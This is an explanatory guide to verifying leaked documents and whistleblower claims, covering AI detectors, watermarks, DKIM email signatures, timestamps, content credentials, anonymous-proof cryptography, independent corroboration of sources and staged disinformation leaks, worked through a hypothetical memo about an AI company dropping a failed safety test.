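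The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) declared it fake based on four tools. Pangram rated the image very likely AI-generated, Sightengine gave a 98% chance that it contained AI, and ZeroGPT gave a 1% chance that it was authentic. SynthID's checker labeled the image "made or edited with OpenAI".

Three of the four matching results, from Pangram, Sightengine and ZeroGPT, are estimates based on the same pixels, and tools of this kind can make the same errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* found that four AI models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, while the mistakes of 136 human participants were largely unrelated to the models' mistakes. Agreement between similar tools therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. The SynthID result deserves more weight because SynthID uses a different method, which looks for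 a deliberately added signal.

The article offered no other support. Lead Stories had asked the Department of Homeland Security and Apple for comment but reported no reply. The image was probably fake, since an ordinary office notice has little reason to pass through an image generator. But the tools could not rule out that someone had cleaned up a real notice or had ChatGPT redraw it to hide who leaked it. A reporter could have checked for this by comparing the image with other notices from the Chicago office or asking people who would have received it. Looking for the setting on an updated iPhone would have tested the memo's claim about Apple, but it would not have shown who wrote the memo, because a real official can circulate a false rumour.

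Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Ursula von der Leyen With Jeffrey Epstein* (2026), an earlier fact-check from September, drew on more evidence. It examined a picture of the European Commission's president with Epstein, in which OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark. The reporter also searched the Justice Department's published Epstein files for the case and document numbers on the picture and found no match, then traced the picture to what appeared to be its original Facebook post, which carried an "AI content" label. The label and the unmatched numbers would have cast serious doubt on the picture even without the watermark.

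### The invented memo

The recipient runs a text detector on an offline computer, and it flags the invented memo as probably AI-written. It also flags one of the three older memos from the court file. That memo's author may have used a chatbot, or the detector may be wrong, but either way the detector can flag a genuine memo from this company. The sender adds that the manager usually drafts memos with the company's own AI model.

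Checking the text for that model's watermark would mean sending the memo to the accused company, which holds the detection key. The recipient decides against this because a watermark would only confirm what the sender has already said, and its absence would prove nothing. The examiner checks the PDF's metadata offline for an AI company's label and finds none.

A genuine screenshot should not have come from an image generator, so the recipient checks it for a watermark. With the sender's agreement, the recipient uploads a strip showing no names or messages to another company's public checker, which finds no watermark. The strip may contain too little of the pattern to detect, and someone who edited the chat in a web browser would have left no watermark. The recipient records the detector's flag and the missing watermark as almost no evidence either way.

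## Digital signatures and other proofs of origin

The recipient of a document mainly wants to know who issued it, whereas detectors and watermarks can suggest that AI helped make it. A digital signature ties a file or message to whoever holds a particular secret key. It is usually better evidence of origin than wording, layout or metadata, because a forger with many genuine documents to copy still can't produce a valid signature without the key.

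The signer has two linked keys, both very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. To sign a memo, the signer's software computes the memo's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the memo, the signature and the public key can check that the three match. If anyone changes the memo afterwards, the check fails.

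A valid signature shows that someone used the private key to sign that exact text. The recipient still has to establish whose key it was and who could use it. Like any authentic document, a signed memo can be inaccurate.

Few office memos carry a digital signature, but most email does. The major email providers have consistently signed outgoing messages since about 2017, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The servers do this automatically, and most senders don't know it happens.

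### How a mail server signs email

The system is called DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, and its purpose is to fight spam and faked sender addresses. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the standard, which works like this:

1. The sender's mail server computes a hash of the message body, including any attachments.
2. The server chooses which header fields to sign, typically the sender, addressee, subject and date, and hashes them together with the body hash.
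3. It signs the result with the private key of its domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. It adds the signature to the message, along with the domain's name, a label called a selector that identifies the key, and often the time of signing.
4. The receiving server uses the domain and selector to look up the public key in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, and checks the signature.

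Anyone who has the raw message can check its signature again later. Errata Security (2020) did so by opening a saved email in Thunderbird, a free mail program, with an add-on that checks signatures. A PDF printout isn't enough, because it lacks the signature and the exact text that the server signed. Since the signature covers attachments, a recipient who has only a memo on its own should ask whether anyone ever emailed it.

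The DKIM signing key belongs to the domain, so a valid signature shows that the company's mail system handled the message, but not who sent it. An administrator, or a colleague at an unlocked computer, could have done so. Crocker and colleagues say that DKIM is not meant to give strong proof of authorship or contents, and that archiving messages was "not a design goal".

The recipient should also check what the signature covers. Someone could have changed any header field that the server did not sign. An optional setting limits the signature to the first part of the body, which lets someone add text after that part without invalidating the signature.

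### What defeats the check

| What happened to the email | Effect | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forwarded it in the usual way | The forwarded copy is a new message without the original signature | The original, saved as a file or forwarded as an attachment |
| A mailing list added a footer or changed the subject | The message no longer matches its signature | A copy from someone who received it directly |
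| Someone printed it or took a screenshot | There is no signature to check | The raw message |
| The company withdrew the public key | The DNS lookup fails | An archive of old keys |
| Someone published the private key | Anyone can now make a valid signature | Proof that the signed email existed before then |
| Someone stole the private key | The thief can sign and backdate messages | Evidence from outside the mail system |

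Most DKIM failures have innocent causes, and a proposed successor would remove one of them. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026, working draft) would have each server record its changes to a message so that a checker could undo them and test the original signature.

Theft of a signing key is harder to rule out. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails from the account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. On a cryptography mailing list, John Levine noted that attackers had tricked their way into Podesta's account and that there was no evidence of a break-in at Gmail itself. Callas (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, replied that such keys had long sat on mail servers at the edge of the network. Undetected theft is a remote possibility at a large provider, but it deserves more thought at a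 small company that runs its own server, especially if the leak came from a hacker.

Companies replace their DKIM keys from time to time, and the old ones disappear from the DNS. Proof of Email's *DKIM Archive* lists nearly 1.2 million saved keys from about 408,000 domains. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) acknowledges that users have to trust the archive's server. The timestamp on each key shows only when the archive saved it, so the key could still be wrong.

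ZK Email also describes a way to recover a lost public key from two emails. In RSA, the usual signing method, the public key consists of a large number *n* and a small one *e*. If *s* is a valid signature and *m* is the number that the server signed, *s*^*e* leaves the remainder *m* when divided by *n*, so *s*^*e* − *m* is a multiple of *n*. A second email gives a second multiple, and their greatest common divisor is *n*, or *n* times a small number that is easy to remove.

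Two forged emails would also share a key, the forger's, so one of the two emails being compared should come from an inbox unconnected to the leak. If the leaked email and an old one that the company's press office sent to a reporter yield the same *n*, both were signed with the same key.

Some people want leaked email to be impossible to prove genuine. *KeyForge* (2019) describes provability as an unintended side effect that makes email theft more damaging, and proposes signatures that still stop spam but later become forgeable. A simpler method is to change keys often and publish the old private ones, so that anyone could have forged an old message. diziet (2023) announced a free tool for this in *DKIM*. According to the tool's page, *dkim-rotate*, leaked emails become deniable within a few days.

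The privacy argument is reasonable, since thieves can also use provable emails for blackmail. But a company that adopted the practice would make its incriminating emails deniable too. The recipient should therefore check a signature on the day the email arrives, and keep the public key with the result. Crocker and colleagues warn that a domain's owner could give one message its own selector and watch for lookups to learn when someone checked it. The recipient can avoid this by taking the key from an archive.

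### The Hunter Biden emails

In 2021 *The Washington Post* obtained a portable drive that supposedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of then-President Joe Biden. Two security experts, Matt Green and Jake Williams, examined it separately. According to the *Post*'s *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), they used digital signatures to verify nearly 22,000 of the almost 129,000 emails, or about one in six.

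They could not reach a firm conclusion about most of the rest. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but people had handled the drive in ways that damaged key files, and Williams noted that several kinds of evidence that might have revealed tampering were missing. The newspaper also looked for outside confirmation and found that Swedish government records supported emails about an office Biden had rented, while bank documents from Senate investigators supported others.

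The verified messages included some about Biden's dealings with a Chinese energy company. But the much-discussed "Big Guy" email could not be authenticated, according to a *Post* report quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022). The thousands of valid signatures on other messages were little evidence that this one was real, because a leaker can mix false emails with real ones, as happened to Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017. Signatures also can't reveal missing emails. A leaker could delete every email that explains the others, and the remaining signatures would still be valid.

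### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date. The owner sends only the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone can later hash the file again and check the service's signature, but they have to trust that the service's clock was right and that it kept its signing key secure. Some services also put hashes in a public blockchain, so that changing a date would mean rewriting records held on many computers. Under European Union law, a timestamp from an approved provider is presumed to give the correct time, so regulators and courts there can readily use one.

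A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the file could be older, because anyone can get a new timestamp for an old forgery. An early date can still settle a dispute. A realistic photograph timestamped in 2015 did not come from an image generator released in 2022, although someone could have altered it by older methods.

A timestamp from before a disputed event can be even more useful. Suppose someone had timestamped the invented memo a week before the AI company published its report. The memo would then show advance knowledge that the report would omit a particular test, which an outsider could hardly have had. The recipient would still need to ask whether the sender had timestamped other files, because a forger could timestamp fifty memos, each about a different test, and later produce only the one that matched the report.

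People rarely timestamp a memo on the day they write it, so the earliest timestamp is usually the recipient's. That timestamp still shows that nobody wrote the memo to fit facts that came out afterwards. A timestamp on a signed email also keeps the signature useful as evidence if the company later publishes its private key.

### C2PA content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. This history, called a content credential, can record which camera or program made the file, when, and what edits followed. It contains a hash of the content, so later changes can be detected. The camera or program signs the credential with a key that a certificate links to the manufacturer or publisher. A program that supports the standard adds a new signed entry when it edits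 the file. AI companies use the same format to label what their tools generate.

Credentials are usually stored with a file's metadata, and they are lost when someone takes a screenshot, changes the file's format or uploads it to many social networks and messaging apps. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence about whether a leaked document is authentic.

Credentials are better supported for photographs than for office documents. Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon added them to some professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs pictures from its camera app. The standard also covers PDFs, but a memo exported from an ordinary word processor normally has no credential. Some newsrooms use the system. The BBC, for example, has attached credentials to material its verification team had checked.

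The recipient has to trust the device as well as the signature. In 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one camera would sign an image it had not originally captured. Even a faultless camera can sign a photograph of a forged page. Murray and Sternfeld argue that no single standard or tool can solve the problem. Their group, which the Library of Congress leads, began with C2PA but has since widened its scope.

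### Proof without a name

A signed email often names the employee who received it, and blacking out the address invalidates the signature. Cryptographers have developed several ways to prove something about a source or a document without revealing the source's identity.

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced *ring signatures* in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). Their example was a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a leak comes from the cabinet. The signer collects the public keys of the whole group, say 200 people. The software then needs 200 numbers that fit together in a loop. It can choose 199 at random, but finding the one that closes the loop requires a group member's private key. The signature looks the same whichever member made it, so the journalist learns only that one of the 200 signed.

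This proves that someone with a member's key vouches for the leak, and the journalist has to trust the list of keys. *YouChoose*, by Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar, points out that every member needs a public key in a trusted directory, which requires the employer's cooperation. The paper proposes proving ownership of a work email account instead. In the simplest version, the employee sends two emails from work through the journalist's computer, which passes on only one of them, chosen at random. The employee then reports which one arrived. Someone without an account would guess right half the time, but would get twenty rounds right only about once in a million tries. The full version needs just one email. It assumes that the employer's server won't flag the journalist's internet address, which is risky at a company that monitors logins.

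A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As *zkSBOM* (2026) explains, an honest person can always produce a convincing proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so. Londhe and colleagues apply this to signed email. Their software takes the raw message as a secret input and proves that the domain's signature is valid and that the words shown come from the message. The rest of the message, including the addressee, can stay hidden. On a laptop, making a proof took as little as 3.8 seconds and checking it took about a fifth of a second.

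The recipient must trust the domain's key and the proof software. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits (Short Paper)* (2025) describes automated tests of an earlier version of the software's text-matching component, run for an hour a day over a week. The tests found 13 bugs, all of which the developers confirmed. Even a flawless proof can mislead if the sender reveals only part of a sentence, such as "remove the test" from "do not remove the test", so the recipient should ask for whole sentences.

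The third approach proves that a web server sent particular data. An ordinary encrypted connection can't prove this to outsiders, because the browser and the server share keys and the user could fabricate the server's side. TLSNotary and a similar system, DECO, bring in a third party who holds part of the key during the connection, so the user can't forge the page alone. The recipient has to trust that this third party did not help the user cheat and that the website's information was correct. For the invented chat, such a proof would be much better than a screenshot because it would expose words changed in the browser. But the sender would have to open the chat again through an unusual connection, which the company might notice.

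Newsrooms and regulators do not appear to use any of these methods routinely. Working with Psst, a group that supports whistleblowers, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) built the tools closest to practical use. ASML's *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst* describes one in which an employee emails a code disguised as a grocery list from a work address, and a server checks the email's DKIM signature. Another uses TLSNotary to show that the employee's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email, without collecting a name. Psst's digital safe can then hold an encrypted disclosure until enough people report the same kind of problem at the same company, according to ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows*. Aztec's *StealthNote* describes an app that uses a Google sign-in to prove which company domain someone's account belongs to while hiding their name and email address.

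Most of these tools authenticate the person rather than the document.

### Leaks without a signature

Most leaked documents carry no digital signature. Memos, chat screenshots and paper notes almost never do, and an email between colleagues may have none if it never left the company's system. A newsroom that insisted on signatures would reject most genuine leaks, and people planning misconduct could protect themselves by not discussing it by email.

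Some emails in a collection may lack valid signatures. In 2025 Bloomberg News examined thousands of emails to and from Jeffrey Epstein. Roughly 45% of those from 2013 to 2022 had valid signatures, according to a passage from Bloomberg's account quoted in the forum thread *Don’t often see mainstream articles refer to Python libraries by name*. The share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020. Bloomberg noted that a failed check alone is not evidence of fabrication.

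According to *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025), Bloomberg's reporters checked the headers of older messages for verification methods that did not yet exist at the time and found none. In spot checks, the headers also matched the formats that each provider used in those years. A forger can edit headers, but the reporters argued that keeping so many consistent across two decades would be difficult. Bloomberg News (2025) concluded that it had strongly authenticated a portion of the emails and had found no meaningful evidence of fakery, although someone had deleted some messages.

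Recipients should not require a signature, but asking for one has little downside when the sender can supply it safely. Suppose that 30% of genuine leaks include a relevant signed email and only one forged leak in a thousand does. A valid signature is then 300 times as likely in a genuine leak as in a forged one, while a missing signature is only about 1.4 times as likely in a forged leak as in a genuine one. The missing signature would be stronger evidence of forgery if the sender claimed to have the original email open at home but sent only a picture of it without explaining why.

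### The notification email

The sender of the invented memo later finds a saved email from the company's document system, an automatic notice that someone has shared a document. The email gives the memo's title and date but does not name the sender, because it went to a team address. The sender supplies the raw message.

The recipient checks the signature against an archived copy of the company's public key and finds it valid. The signature covers the sender's address, the addressee, the subject, the date and the whole body. The same key verifies an ordinary email that a colleague received from the company that month, so the archived copy is very probably correct. The signature is dated the same day as the memo, several weeks before the company published its report. The recipient has the raw email timestamped the same day, in case the company ever publishes its private key.

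Unless someone stole the key or misused the mail system, the company sent this email, and a document with that title existed before the report came out. An outsider who read the report and then invented the memo could not have produced the email.

The signature does not cover the memo, because the notice contains only a link to it. The title mentions changes to the report but not the failed test, and someone with access could have put false text under a real title. An employee could also have created a document with that title to trigger the notice, but would have had to plan the forgery weeks before the report appeared. The recipient records the email as strong evidence that the document existed and as modest support for the text of the PDF. It is still unknown whether the company removed a failed test.

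## Checking the claim against independent evidence

The signed email doesn't show that anyone removed a failed test. To establish that, the recipient needs evidence that the sender could not have arranged. Open-source investigators look for such evidence by breaking a document into separate statements and checking each one against records and people outside it.

### Sorting the statements

The recipient first lists every statement in the memo and the screenshot that could turn out to be wrong, including details mentioned in passing, and then notes who could have known each one. A chatbot with web access can collect public information about a manager within minutes, including obscure details, so an obscure fact is not necessarily inside knowledge.

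For the invented memo, the list might look like this:

| Statement | Who could have known it | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager held the post named in the memo | Anyone | Staff profiles, conference programmes |
| The report covers the model the memo names | Anyone | The published report |
| The ticket had a particular title | Employees with access to the tracking system | Someone else who used the system |
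| A meeting took place two days before the memo | People who were invited, and colleagues who could see their calendars | Someone who attended |
| An earlier draft included the test | The report's authors and the outside reviewer | The reviewer's copy |
| The model failed the test | People who ran the test or saw the results | Test records, or engineers who saw them |

The public statements are worth checking first because checking them takes little time and a serious error might end the inquiry. If they are correct, they add almost nothing to the memo's credibility. Most of the effort should go into the last four rows. Even a correct detail there rules out only forgers without inside knowledge, so the recipient also has to check the last two statements, on which the accusation depends.

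### Where to look

Checking official registers is a good way to expose people and companies that don't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes articles on African news sites by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Investigators searched Norway's national research database and the university's library and found no trace of him. The picture used for Godsin also appeared on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Registers have gaps, but a doctorate normally produces a thesis, and the only sign of Godsin was his byline on 53 articles.

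Web archives keep dated copies of pages, so they can show who was on a team in March even if the company has since deleted the name. A copy from before the leak is the most useful because the sender is less likely to have created the page to support the memo. Staff profiles are weaker evidence because people write their own. Some networking sites also tell members who has viewed their profile, which could alert the manager.

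Public calendars and event programmes can reveal conflicts with a document. If a memo places a manager at a meeting while the manager was giving a talk abroad, the conflict would need an explanation, such as the manager having joined by video.

Satellite and street-level pictures help when a document makes a claim about a place. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* describes a fake environmental charity whose website carried a story about severe pollution in Norway's Nitelva River. Researchers attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Dated satellite images might have shown discoloured water, but many pollutants are invisible from above, so the local water authority would have been a better source. For the invented memo, pictures could show little more than whether the office was open when the meeting took place.

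Former employees know things that never appear online. In the food-delivery hoax, former Uber employees said the company had no separate Uber Eats badge, according to TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax* (2026), a summary of an interview with Newton. Old papers and archived team pages are better ways to find such people than asking the sender, who could refer the recipient to a friend. The recipient should begin with open questions, such as how the company prepared its reports, and not mention the memo, because a witness who hears the details first may come to sincerely believe they remember them.

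An outside specialist can judge whether the test in the memo makes technical sense. If the accusation concerns a public model, they may also be able to reproduce the model's behaviour. They usually need only a description of the test.

### When two sources are really one

Two sources are independent if the mistake or lie behind one could not also have produced the other. Two former employees who know about the removed test only from reading the same leaked memo count as one source, even if both are honest. News coverage can also repeat a single source. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, notes that some outlets gave credibility to the food-delivery allegations before other journalists exposed the supporting evidence as AI-generated. That early coverage was not independent confirmation because it relied on the same anonymous poster.

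The recipient traces each confirmation back to someone who saw the event or to a record made at the time. The recipient asks witnesses whether they saw the event themselves, when they first heard about it, and whether they have read the memo or talked to anyone who has. For a web page, the recipient looks for the earliest copy and any sources the page cites. Two confirmations that trace back to the same person count as one source.

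Independence can also be partial. Two people who attended a meeting can separately confirm that it happened, but if they have since discussed it, their agreement about who said what is weaker evidence.

A forger can also fabricate the evidence that seems to confirm a claim. OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had ChatGPT draft emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of Nimbus Hub Consulting. The firm had a website with a team page, and some of the people on it had LinkedIn profiles. The profiles matched the website, but whoever invented the firm could have made both.

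### Staged whistleblowers

Storm-1516 uses this method on a large scale. VIGINUM, an agency of the French government's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), analysed 77 of the group's operations between August 2023 and March 2025. In 45 of them, the story first appeared on a disposable social media account, and many of these accounts supposedly belonged to whistleblowers. VIGINUM believes the operators recruited people for more than half of the operations to record voice-overs, pose as whistleblowers or play other parts. In one video, a woman who said she worked at Cartier in New York accused Ukraine's first lady of spending over a million dollars there. Fact-checkers identified the woman as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The group also forges invoices and entries in public registers.

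Its operators use old accounts to make their witnesses look established. "Jules Vincent", supposedly a freelance environmental journalist, had an X account that dated from 2018 but began posting about ecology only on 15 November 2023, twelve days before a video under his name accused Ukraine's president of planning to bury toxic waste. Three YouTube accounts that the group used in September 2023 were all opened on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier. An account's age is therefore poor evidence that its owner is real. Evidence that people outside the story dealt with the owner before it began is more useful.

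The group sometimes publishes fake articles under a real person's name. In February 2026 a site imitating the French outlet FranceSoir published supposed emails linking Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, under the name of Victor Cousin, a reporter at *Le Parisien*. According to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, the operators had set up 91 earlier fake articles under his name to make the story credible. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, describe two checks that did not rely on the fake site. They asked Cousin, who said he had not written the article. They also searched the hundreds of released emails between Epstein and the modelling agent Jean-Luc Brunel, his correspondent in the supposed emails, and found no mention of Macron.

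Huet and colleagues also investigated a video in which a "James Okafor" said the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had injured him while piloting a plane at Lydd Airport in England. An airport manager told them no such accident had happened and nobody by that name had ever worked there. This was good evidence because the airport would know who had worked there. Since the story alleged a cover-up, an accident investigator's records would have been a useful second check.

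OpenAI's threat report also describes forgeries. Scammers probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association card and fake attorney registration records. Looking the lawyer up in the state's public register is a better test than studying the card. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement quoted an official as saying that operators had forged American county court documents and shown them to a social media platform to try to trigger a takedown. OpenAI had only the user's account of this. Neither case involved a leak from a company.

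Other operations send their fakes directly to the people who check them. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted over 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers since September 2024, and nearly 600 pieces of false content that misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Debunk.org, one of the targets, analysed 339 of the emails in *AI-powered propaganda* and found that over half of the visual material was altered or AI-generated. Clemson Media Forensics Hub found that the same network stole the identities of moderately well-known people. If a supposed expert vouches for a leak, the recipient should contact that expert at an address found independently.

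These operations are common but often crude. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the group has produced more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, a quarter of which involved AI. But Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger without making them much more sophisticated, and SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reported that the operation's emails now have much less effect on fact-checkers in southeast Europe. Most of the documented targets are politicians and governments, so the figures don't show how often someone stages a leak from a company.

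### The Anthropic leak

In March 2026 the magazine *Fortune* verified a leak from Anthropic, largely from where the files were stored. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting, so close to 3,000 unpublished files were in a store that anyone could search.

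Two researchers, Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, located and reviewed the material separately. *Fortune* also asked Pauwels to assess it. Someone faking the leak would have had to put the draft into the data store that served Anthropic's own blog, among thousands of unused banners, logos and other files. An intruder might have planted one document there, so the location was not quite conclusive. Because the researchers worked separately, it was very unlikely that either had invented the find. But both had read the same files, so although they independently confirmed where the draft was, there was still only one source for its contents.

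*Fortune* told Anthropic about the store, and the company closed public access to it the same day. Anthropic blamed "human error" and called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication". It confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers and that it considered the model its most capable yet. It also confirmed that one of the leaked PDFs described a real retreat for European chief executives.

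That settled whether the material was authentic, but not whether everything in the draft was accurate. The draft's claim that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" was still the company's opinion of its own product. In April, Anthropic officially announced Mythos and gave cybersecurity professionals controlled access to it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The controlled access matched the draft's plan to give defenders a head start.

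The invented memo would be harder to confirm. It came from a person, so the recipient can't point others to a public copy. A company accused of hiding a failed test would also have more reason to deny it than Anthropic had to deny a leak that made its product look powerful.

### Fakes among genuine files

Genuine files can make a false one more believable. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a case involving David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government. In October 2016 hackers tricked him into entering his email password on a fake Google page. About two weeks later CyberBerkut, which calls itself a pro-Russian hacktivist group, published several of his documents. Citizen Lab found extensive changes in only one of them, a report on an investigative project at the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty.

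The original listed 14 articles and the published version listed 24. Someone had also removed references to Radio Liberty, so the project looked like a secret programme that paid Russian journalists and activists, including the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, to attack the government. Almost all the added articles were real, so a reporter who checked only whether they existed might have trusted the document more. The false part was that Satter's project had supported them, and a reporter could have discovered this only by checking that connection.

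Citizen Lab proved the alteration by comparing the published version with Satter's original. It did the same with documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. CyberBerkut had published altered copies in 2015, and a site called DC Leaks later released unaltered copies, apparently without its operators noticing the conflict. In one budget, the forger had put a dollar amount in the column for approval dates. A forger could now use a chatbot to catch a slip like that, but comparing the document with a second copy works even when the forger makes no mistakes.

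A recipient should verify each important document in a leak separately. The genuine files show that the leaker had access to real material, which a forger also needs to make a convincing fake.

Proof that a document was stolen from someone's computers does not show that its contents are true, because the owner may have planted a fake there. This may have happened in 2017, when emails stolen from Macron's campaign were leaked. The campaign quickly said that the leak included fakes, and France's electoral authority urged the media not to spread it. After the vote, campaign staff said that they had probably planted some of the fakes themselves to waste the intruders' time, though Citizen Lab considered this uncertain.

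The campaign's warning was reasonable, but it didn't identify the false files. When someone says that a leak contains fakes, whoever is checking it should ask which files are fake and whether the originals are available. Citizen Lab points out that victims may be unable or unwilling to publish sensitive originals. People in Navalny's position have a harder task because the original belongs to someone else.

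### Putting the allegation to the accused

A company should have a chance to answer before anyone publishes an accusation against it, and it may have the record that explains the memo. Before contacting the company, the recipient should finish the checks that won't alert it and save copies of any public evidence, since the company may remove that evidence, as Anthropic did within a day.

The safest questions are about what the company did and don't mention a document. The recipient could ask whether the company left any safety test results out of its last three reports and, if so, which ones and why. That question doesn't reveal a date, a ticket number or any of the memo's wording, and many people could have prompted it. If only four people knew about the test, even this question could expose the sender, so the sender and recipient should discuss the risk beforehand. The company needs enough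 detail to give a fair answer, so the recipient can add details in a second round, preferably ones that have also come from someone else.

A confirmation is the most valuable reply, especially if it embarrasses the company, but it covers only what the company confirms. For example, "We revised the report before publication" does not confirm that the revision removed a failed test. A refusal to comment is almost worthless as evidence, because companies often refuse whether or not an allegation is true.

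A general denial does little to help verify a claim. During the food-delivery hoax, a DoorDash executive told Axios that the allegations were "antithetical to how DoorDash operates", which was true but gave reporters nothing to check. The Lydd Airport manager's reply was much more useful because it included two factual claims that reporters could check against staff and accident records.

The invented company might say that it only replaced a faulty test run with a repeat. The recipient should then ask for the dates and logs of both runs and have an outside engineer review them. If the records support the explanation, the accusation fails even if the memo is genuine. If they contradict it, the false explanation is itself evidence against the company.

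### The meeting

The recipient finds 19 former employees of the invented company in the acknowledgements of its old technical papers and writes to several of them. One, who left a month after the memo's date, agrees to talk. An archived team page lists this person, and a co-author at another organisation confirms that they worked at the company.

The recipient asks the former employee how the company prepared its public reports. Without prompting, the former employee describes a meeting held on the date in the memo and called by the manager the memo names. They attended the meeting and have not seen the memo or heard about it from anyone. They remember a discussion of late changes to the report, but not whether anybody proposed removing a test.

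This is good evidence that the meeting took place, and an outsider would have struggled to learn about it. It adds little support for the accusation, because teams often meet before publishing a report. The recipient doesn't know who the sender is, so the sender and the person contacted could be friends. But the sender probably didn't arrange the conversation, because the recipient chose whom to contact.

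The outside reviewer, whom the published report thanks by name, declines to discuss drafts because of a confidentiality agreement. An honest reviewer would probably say this whatever the draft contained. The recipient writes the questions for the company but does not send them yet.

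## Weighing the findings and deciding what to do

The recipient's findings are mixed. The file and layout match the company's, but a detector flagged the text. A former employee confirmed the meeting, and the company's mail server signed a notice naming the memo. Counting the findings for and against would give the detector's flag as much weight as the signed notice. With Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, the recipient can weigh each finding separately.

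The rule is easiest to use with odds. If one packet in ten like this one is genuine, the odds that it is genuine are 1 to 9. The recipient multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding:

odds after the finding = odds before it × (probability of the finding if the memo is genuine ÷ probability of the finding if it is fabricated)

Probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 3 to 1 are 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A finding with a ratio above 1 raises the probability that the memo is genuine, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it. A finding with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, even if it looks impressive.

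### What cheap forgery does to the ratio

Suppose that half of genuine insiders could supply a long technical report, but only 2% of hoaxers would take the trouble to write one. The report's likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 2, or 25, which raises a 10% chance that the sender is genuine to about 74%. If a chatbot lets half of hoaxers produce such a report, the ratio falls to 1 and the chance stays at 10%, so the report is no longer evidence that the sender is genuine. Newton described this change in Platformer.

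When forgery is easier, more fakes arrive, which also lowers the starting odds that a packet is genuine. If the number of fakes triples and the number of genuine packets stays the same, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27, a probability of less than 4%.

### What philosophers say about trusting recordings

Philosophers have debated the same problem for video. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains this with Fallis's example of harmless king snakes that have nearly the same colouring as the venomous coral snake. The colouring warns a predator only to the extent that venomous snakes have it more often than harmless ones, so each mimic makes it a poorer warning. The ratio of those two rates is a likelihood ratio. Video used to have a high likelihood ratio partly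 because it was expensive to fake, unlike a sketch or a spoken statement, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

Rini (2020) worries instead, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, that recordings will stop serving as a check on what people say. She argues that they sometimes correct false testimony directly. In 1974 President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often the effect is indirect, because people have a reason to describe an event truthfully if they know someone may have recorded it. Rini expects a series of public disputes over recordings to reduce them to the level of testimony, no more trustworthy than whoever made them.

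Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that viewers have always relied on both the recording and a profession with rules about how to make, edit and publish recordings. He cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who pointed out that digital editing had not destroyed trust in news photographs, because newsrooms punish photographers who manipulate them. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people's testimony can be checked against other people's, in which case society could cope if video lost its special status.

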